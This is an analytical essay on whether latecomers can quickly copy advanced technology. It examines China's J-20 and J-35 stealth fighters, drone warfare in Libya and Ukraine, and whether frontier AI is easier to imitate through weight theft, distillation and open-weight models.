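In June 2026 Military Times quoted Major Derek Ecklebe, a fellow at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, as saying that the J-35 replicates features of the F-35 but puts hardware performance ahead of adaptable software and new tactics. If he is right, China has reproduced the visible parts more successfully than the software and tactics, which fits the Gillis' argument well. However, Ecklebe was mainly studying how Chinese strategists think about stealth, and outsiders cannot inspect the J-35's code.

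### The J-20 with Chinese engines

The Gillis' best evidence against the J-20 was its engines, but that evidence is now dated. In *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A*, an article for the state-run Global Times, Li (2026) reports that most of the J-20s at the 2018 Zhuhai air show still had Russian engines, but that by the 2021 show China was displaying a version with Chinese engines. Li also quotes a military commentator who says the Chinese engines can sustain supersonic cruise but gives no test results.

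Those engines came from the WS-10 family. The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) described the WS-10 as reportedly derived from both a Russian fighter engine and the CFM56, which powers many Airbus and Boeing airliners. China always meant the WS-10 as a stopgap until the more powerful WS-15 was ready.

The J-20A is an upgraded J-20 meant to use the WS-15 engine. Observers saw the first prototype in December 2022, and the aircraft first flew at Zhuhai in a rehearsal on 4 December 2026, according to Newdick (2026), in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*. *FOTO Analitičari su ovo dugo čekali* (2026), a report in the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list that day, still called the switch to the WS-15 and the pace of deliveries to combat units the key question. Edson and Saunders write that China has begun to overcome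 its dependence on Russian engines, but Ecklebe says that unreliable WS-10 and Russian engines limit how often J-20s can fly.

The Gillis were therefore right that developing the engine would be slow and hard, but anyone who concluded in 2019 that China would stay dependent on Russia for engines would have been wrong within a few years.

The J-20's development time depends on which start and end dates are used. The Gillis count from the late 1990s and get twenty years. The Aviationist dates the start of development to 2006–07 and the Chinese air force's choice of the design to 2008, nine years before the aircraft entered service. The US Air Force chose the F-22 in 1991 and got it into service fourteen years later, so China was faster by this measure. But the J-20 that entered service in 2017 lacked the engine its designers wanted. If the programme is complete only when the version with the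 WS-15 engine reaches combat units, China has needed at least eighteen years.

### Quantity and quality

Balestrieri reports that open-source trackers put the J-20 fleet at roughly 500, compared with the 187 F-22s that the United States built. The F-22's one-off costs of about $30 billion come to $160 million per aircraft, but would come to $60 million each if spread over 500. China's development costs are secret, but even if catching up saved it nothing on research, it could still pay less per fighter by building more of them.

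Kazianis (2026), in *China’s J-20 And J-35A Stealth Fighters Don’t Have To Beat US Military*, argues that numbers may matter more than matching American quality. He uses a formula from 1916, now known as Lanchester's square law, in which a force's strength equals the quality of each unit times the square of the number of units. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. A force outnumbered three to one therefore needs aircraft nine times as good to be equally strong, and Kazianis writes that nobody thinks American jets are that much better.

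The law assumes that every aircraft can find a target, which stealth is supposed to prevent. A force that outnumbered its enemy three to one would lose its advantage if only one in nine of its aircraft could find a target. Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China’s peer stealth threat* (2025), a sceptical opinion piece, quotes F-15 pilots who compared exercises against the F-22 to a football match in which one team is invisible. So a ninefold difference is not absurd if the J-20 is easy to detect and the F-22 is not.

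Asia Times suggests that the J-20 could "plausibly" look as large to radar as an ordinary F/A-18 Super Hornet, but no foreign government has published a measurement. Asia Times also says that American F-22s and F-35s would outnumber J-20s by four to one, though that ratio includes American fighters that might be thousands of miles from a war over Taiwan.

Other experts are more cautious. James Anderson, a former acting under secretary of defense for policy, told Fox News in 2023 that espionage had made the J-20 more advanced than it would otherwise be, but that the jet is hard to compare with the F-22 "short of actual combat". Balestrieri adds that Chinese pilots trail American ones, and that China last fought a war in 1979.

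### Farley's objection

Robert Farley objected that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else. Russia, Britain and France had designed advanced fighters for decades while China was still making variants of old Soviet ones. If experience matters as much as the Gillis say, China should not have passed those countries.

Some of these countries never really competed. Britain, for example, joined the F-35 programme instead of building its own stealth fighter. Russia is a better comparison because it tried to build one, the Su-57, and China had once learned from it. China now has far more stealth fighters than Russia, and far more money. Edson and Saunders put China's defence spending at about $90 billion in 2011 and $235 billion in 2024. Farley's comparison suggests that a rich latecomer can overcome a shortage of experience, but it doesn't show how much of China's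 progress came from copying and how much from spending more.

The brothers answered in The Diplomat that second place "might mean comparatively little". Because tiny flaws can expose a stealth aircraft to radar, the last step towards perfection is the most important, as well as the most difficult and expensive. Radars also keep improving, so an aircraft that meets an earlier standard of stealth may still be detected.

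Radar physics supports part of this. A small flaw can greatly increase the radar reflection from a very stealthy aircraft, because the aircraft otherwise reflects so little. But the distance at which a given radar detects an aircraft grows only with the fourth root of the reflection. An aircraft that reflects ten times as much is visible from about 1.8 times as far away, and one that reflects a hundred times as much from about 3.2 times as far. That difference in range could easily decide a duel between two stealth fighters, but an imperfect stealth fighter can still get much closer to its target undetected than a non-stealthy one can.

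China's fighters may be good enough for some missions even if they are inferior to America's. Edson and Saunders write that the J-20, with its stealth and long-range missiles, is optimised for attacking the tankers and radar planes that support American strikes. On such a mission it would have to get within missile range of a large, slow aircraft, but would not need to beat an F-22. The Gillis argued that China had tried to compete with the United States "on its own turf", and cited the J-20's lack of a cannon for close combat, but a J-20 attacking tankers would have little need for one. China's neighbours can also imagine it fighting air forces other than that of the United States, and the world's second-best fighters would be superior to those of most of these opponents.

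### A slow copy and a lasting gap

The Gillis argue that copying a modern weapon is slow and costly, and that the American lead will therefore last. The record since 2019 supports the first claim much better than the second.

Despite its advantages, China spent decades on fighter engines. The J-20 entered service twelve years after the F-22, and the J-35 ten years after the F-35. Matt McInnis of the Institute for the Study of War gave a similar figure in The Aviationist's report. He estimated that espionage and Russian know-how had cut China's lag from 20–30 years to 10–15. If his estimate is right, imitation helped China a lot but still left it far behind.

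However, a ten-year lag matters less when the leader stops building, because even a slow imitator can then catch up. The United States stopped building the F-22 while China kept improving the J-20 and making more of them. But the United States did continue to build and upgrade the F-35.

Bombers are better evidence of a lasting gap, because the B-2 still has no foreign equivalent. China had not fielded its planned H-20 stealth bomber by June 2025, according to Asia Times. It flies the H-6, which is based on a Soviet design from the 1950s.

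A newer aircraft is the hardest evidence to fit into the argument. On 26 December 2024, images appeared on Chinese social media of a stealth fighter in flight that Edson and Saunders class as sixth-generation, the generation after the F-22 and F-35. A prototype is a long way from a working weapon, as the J-31's thirteen years suggest. But the United States has no sixth-generation fighter in service for China to copy, so what China achieves with this one will depend much more on the experience it gained while copying the previous generation.

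## Whether the argument applies to drones and AI

The Gillis' argument concerns weapons that a rival has to match. A country that can keep an aircraft carrier away with missiles, or fight a war with drones made from hobby parts, may not need to match the leader's weapons. Artificial intelligence raises a different problem for the argument, because anyone who copies the file containing an AI model can run it almost at once.

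### Cheap counter-systems

Gady's comparison of a cheap missile with a costly carrier is the simplest form of the objection. Gilli and Gilli reply in part that countermeasures only cancel the benefit an enemy gets from its weapon. Missiles may keep a carrier away from the Chinese coast, but they can't escort Chinese tankers across the Indian Ocean. A state that wants to use force far from home needs its own ships and aircraft.

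This is a good answer when a country wants to replace the United States as a global power, but a weaker one for a war over Taiwan, where China might get what it wants just by keeping American forces out for a few weeks.

Mauro Gilli also told Gady that an expensive platform can be worth its cost if it makes the enemy spend even more. His example was the American B-1 bomber, which led the Soviet Union to buy extremely expensive air defences with money it might have spent on offensive weapons.

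Gilli and Gilli also expected remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles to become more sophisticated and costly, until they resembled manned aircraft. The war in Ukraine has since tested that expectation.

### Drones before and after 2022

At the Zhuhai air show in November 2018, China displayed a mock-up of a stealth drone, the CH-7. In *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* (2018), Gilli and Gilli called fears about Chinese copying and the spread of drones "largely exaggerated". They argued that an autonomous stealth drone needs larger and more complex software than the J-20, and that it would work as part of a network only as good as its weakest part. They also pointed out that Iran's supposed copy of a crashed American drone had no landing gear.

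Four months later Mauro Gilli told Gady that the predictions of 2012–2016 now looked "surreal". Analysts had said that drones were cheap and easy to build and that drone wars would soon begin, but the debate had almost completely faded.

Fighting over western Libya resumed the next month, and by November 2019 it had involved more than 1,040 recorded drone strikes. In *Drone warfare*, a NATO Defense College brief of October 2022, Andrea Gilli used Libya to argue that the sceptics had still been largely right. One side lost 22 of its 24 drones and the other lost between a third and a half, mostly where air defences were present and working. Azerbaijan did much better with the same types of drone in 2020, but its opponent, Armenia, had no integrated air defence.

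The first months of the war in Ukraine fitted this pattern too. In *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) quote a Ukrainian pilot who said that the Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish armed drone about the size of a light aircraft, was very useful in the first days but "almost useless" once Russia had built up its air defences. Russian early-warning radars can detect such a drone from up to 126 miles away.

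The Gilli brothers did not foresee how much small drones would matter. Ukraine made almost no drones before the invasion of February 2022. President Volodymyr Zelensky later put its capacity at 4 million a year, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. Davis (2025) writes in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that cheap drones "have transformed the character of war" because they let armies use precise weapons in huge numbers.

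In his 2022 brief, Andrea Gilli expected small commercial drones to make the battlefield deadlier without revolutionising war, and he advised against rebuilding armed forces around cheap robots. In *Future Warfare*, a set of lecture slides from April 2025, he put "ubiquitous drones" at the top of his list for Ukraine but still maintained that "War is not changing" (Gilli, 2025).

Some of this disagreement is about the word "revolution". Andrea Gilli's brief sets a high standard, under which drones would have to get through air defences easily, work without much support and make close combat obsolete. Drones in Ukraine don't meet that standard. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* credits Ukraine's recent gains less to drones themselves than to better integration of drones, infantry and artillery. But tanks changed how armies fought without making infantry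 obsolete.

Small drones are stronger evidence against the forecasts than against the theory of imitation. A small drone consists largely of motors, cameras, radios and batteries already available on the consumer market. A drone with fifty parts has 1,225 pairs of parts that could conflict, compared with about 45 billion in a modern fighter. The theory implies that such a weapon should spread quickly, as weapons did around 1900. Experience still mattered. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025), who interviewed people in Ukraine, attribute the country's drones to an "ecosystem" of soldiers, volunteers, charities and drone schools. But Ukraine built most of that ecosystem in about three years of war rather than over decades.

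Gilli and Gilli expected important weapons to keep getting more complex, but millions of important weapons in Ukraine are simple. So even if complexity explains why fighter jets are hard to copy, it may be a poor guide to which weapons will matter.

### What the brothers said about AI

The 2019 article mentions AI only briefly. Gilli and Gilli write that machine learning can complement human creativity and intuition but cannot replace them, so designers will still need experience. They also expect countries to have to invest massively in many disciplines, and go through trial and error, before they can integrate AI into weapons. They leave open whether new technology will transform production enough to change how imitation works.

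In *Imitation, innovation, disruption*, a NATO Defense College brief from December 2019, Gilli and Gilli list AI among the "so-called disruptive technologies" that many people expect to give weaker countries a cheap alternative to a traditional arms industry. They reply that disruption, like imitation, has become more demanding, especially for ships and aircraft that must face a capable enemy.

Andrea Gilli had set out the reasoning more fully earlier that year in *Preparing for "NATO-mation"* (Gilli 2019). He argues that the steam engine took about a century to have its full economic effect, and that computers, introduced in the early 1950s, hardly affected productivity statistics until the mid-1990s. He adds that a new technology creates shortages of whatever people use alongside it. For example, drones made video surveillance cheap, but armed forces then needed more bandwidth and more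 analysts to watch the video.

He also considers the possibility that AI is easy to use in battle. In that case, he writes, no country could keep a military advantage for long, because its competitors would quickly catch up or find a counter-system. He offers this as reassurance against a sudden shift of power, but it is bad news for the country in the lead. He warns that a country investing heavily in a fast-spreading technology may end up subsidising its adversaries, which is the advantage of backwardness that Gerschenkron described.

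Neither brother seems to have extended their argument to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Andrea Gilli led a 2020 study for the NATO Defense College on how the alliance should adopt AI, and his 2025 slides mention AI for strategy and planning. The University of St Andrews's list of his selected publications covers drones, NATO and submarine-hunting, but not frontier AI. Other writers on Chinese AI rarely mention the article. Applying the article's two conditions for easy imitation to frontier models therefore extends the brothers' argument in a way they might not accept.

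### Copying a model

One condition is that the leader's know-how spreads easily. Hackers took fifty terabytes of American data, including data on fighters, but this did not give them a working aircraft. Stealing an AI model's weights, the file of learned numbers that makes it work, would give a thief something much closer to a finished product.

Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, V3 and R1, illustrate the size of such a file. Each has 671 billion parameters, or learned numbers. At one byte per parameter, the file is about 671 gigabytes, roughly a seventy-fifth of the hackers' haul, and fits on a portable drive. In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, Mok judged in early 2025 that the two models were on a par with leading OpenAI models at a small fraction of the price. Someone with the file, the much smaller program describing the model's structure, and a server with enough memory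 can get answers as good as the developer's.

Tacit knowledge protects a trained AI model much less than it protects a jet engine. A factory copying an engine may fail because nobody there knows why a cooling hole has a particular diameter. An AI company's engineers also rely on judgements that they can't fully explain, but training has already captured the results of those judgements in the model's weights, and someone who steals the weights can run the model without knowing why they have the values they do.

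Imitators also have legal ways to learn. Researchers have published many of the basic methods. Google researchers, for example, described the transformer, the design behind most large language models, in 2017. Some developers also release their models' weights for anyone to download and adapt. Rai's *Why China's Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley* (2026) describes such "open-weight" models as a Chinese bet. DeepSeek released its V4 model under open licensing in April 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *DeepSeek and others*. American companies can study these models too, so copying can go in both directions.

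Distillation lets an imitator learn from a stronger model whose weights are secret. The imitator sends that model many questions, collects its answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This requires only access to the stronger model, which the owner may be selling to the public. The owner can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts or hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning, and the copy is likely to be worst at tasks the questions did not cover. Despite these limits, imitators have no comparable method for copying a fighter such as the F-22.

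### Chips, data centres and experienced staff

The other condition, that the imitator can acquire the necessary equipment and skills fairly easily, is much harder to meet. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips or more, running together for weeks or months in data centres with very large supplies of power. It also takes people who know which data to use, how to test an idea on a small scale before a large run, and what to do when the run goes wrong.

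*Where has Chinese AI gone* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index to compare the scale of American and Chinese AI. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, about 23 times as much as the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese AI. The United States also had 5,427 data centres, ten times as many as any other country. The gap in total spending is probably smaller than the gap in private investment, because these figures exclude state funding, on which China relies more heavily.

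Stolen weights would not remove these barriers, because they don't include the training data, the record of failed experiments or the chips. A thief could train the stolen model further, or use it to write examples and code for a new one, which would be a useful head start. But to train a stronger successor from scratch, the thief would need most of what the original developer had. Meanwhile the developer would be working on its next model, and the stolen one might be out of date within months. The stolen model would still be as capable as it was on the day of the theft, which matters if the thief wants it for a specific task, such as finding security flaws.

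AI also differs from stealth in how specific its industrial capacity is. The Gillis say that the capacity to make weapons has become both massive and specific, so civilian industry is of little help. The capacity to make frontier AI is massive but not very specific. Civilian companies build the models, and the same chips can train a model for online shopping or for military planning. This makes AI more like German steel and chemicals before the First World War than like radar-absorbing coatings.

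The chips fit the brothers' argument better. Making them requires extreme precision and long experience, as making jet engines does. Foreigners can also sell or withhold the capacity that China lacks, as they could with the milling machines that the Soviet Union bought for its submarine propellers. Rai reports that the US government has cut Chinese developers off from the most advanced chips. But this has not stopped developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which according to Rai have concentrated on systems that don't need the most powerful hardware.

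### How far behind China is

In May 2025 Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones, and named computing power and chip manufacturing among the main obstacles to catching up. By April 2026 Rai was describing Chinese models as almost as good as the best, and *Where has Chinese AI gone* counted two of them in one global top ten. China's fighters, by contrast, entered service ten to twelve years after the American aircraft they resemble. Girishankar (2026) notes that China made progress in AI in 2025 despite its shortage of chips, but still could not produce a certified jet engine.

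Benchmarks may overstate how close followers are to the leaders, because a model distilled from a stronger one can do well on familiar kinds of test but less well on long, unfamiliar work. UnHerd (2026) relayed a report that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu rivalled Anthropic's Mythos at some cybersecurity tasks, but added that Chinese models still lagged in broader abilities such as working autonomously.

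A lag of months also matters more in AI than in aviation. A fighter stays in service for decades, but developers replace their AI models much sooner, so a follower only months behind may never have the best model.

Still, the evidence from AI fits the old view, that latecomers can easily catch up by copying, much better than the J-20 does. Chinese AI companies have stayed fairly close to the leaders with much less private money and worse chips. Some of their success comes from their own engineering, so it doesn't show how much they owe to copying.

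### AI in place of experience

If AI can supply the expertise that latecomers lack, it could also weaken the argument about fighters and submarines. In 2019 the brothers thought machine learning could only complement human intuition, which was reasonable at the time but is much harder to defend now. The models that UnHerd described can pinpoint security bugs, for example, which usually takes an experienced specialist.

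Even a much better AI model would need facts that nobody has recorded. An AI that read the surviving files on Fogbank, a material used in American nuclear warheads, would have found the same recipe that misled the engineers. It might have guessed sooner that an impurity mattered, but someone would still have had to make the material and test it. Similarly, if a fighter engine exploded on the test stand, AI might suggest a cause, but engineers would still have to build and test a fix. AI could help more with software, which engineers can partly test without building anything physical.

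China might also get this help from AI. Its engine makers may be a decade or more behind, but the AI models available to them are only months behind. An American engine company's main advantage would then be its private test records and experienced staff, which it could use alongside AI. AI might therefore speed up China's engine development, though China would still need to test its engines, and it would speed up American development as well.

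### Spreading AI through the economy

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks the contest over who has the best technology gets too much attention. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that spreading a technology through the economy matters more than inventing it first. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) summarise and debate his case in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

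Ding focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses in most industries. Germany had the leading chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more by spreading basic chemical processes and machine tools across many industries. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics, yet computers spread more widely through the American economy. Ding attributes such differences largely to skills, because a country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt a technology, in addition to a few brilliant inventors. He thinks the United States is better placed than China to develop those skills for AI.

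This resembles the Gillis' idea of absorptive capacity, applied to a whole economy. It also makes stolen weights seem less important, because a country could obtain an excellent model and gain little from it if its companies don't know how to use it. McDonald and Burrows argue in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that deploying AI at scale matters far more than having the most powerful model. Kunertova (2026) makes a similar argument about military power in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, saying that NATO's advantage will come from integrating AI across the alliance.

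Cheap open models could help China with this kind of spread, even if they are slightly worse than the best American ones. *Where has Chinese AI gone* reports that DeepSeek V3.2 cost 33 times less to use than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026) describes Chinese plans for an economy powered by AI. Ding's judgement that the United States is ahead in skills dates from 2024, and prices and government plans have changed since.

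Drezner objects that Ding's theory explains the past better than it predicts the future, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. The benefits may also take decades to appear, which makes the theory hard to test while countries are still competing. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. If AI can do the work of the engineers who adapt it to each industry, a shortage of those engineers will hold a country back much less than it did with electricity or computers.
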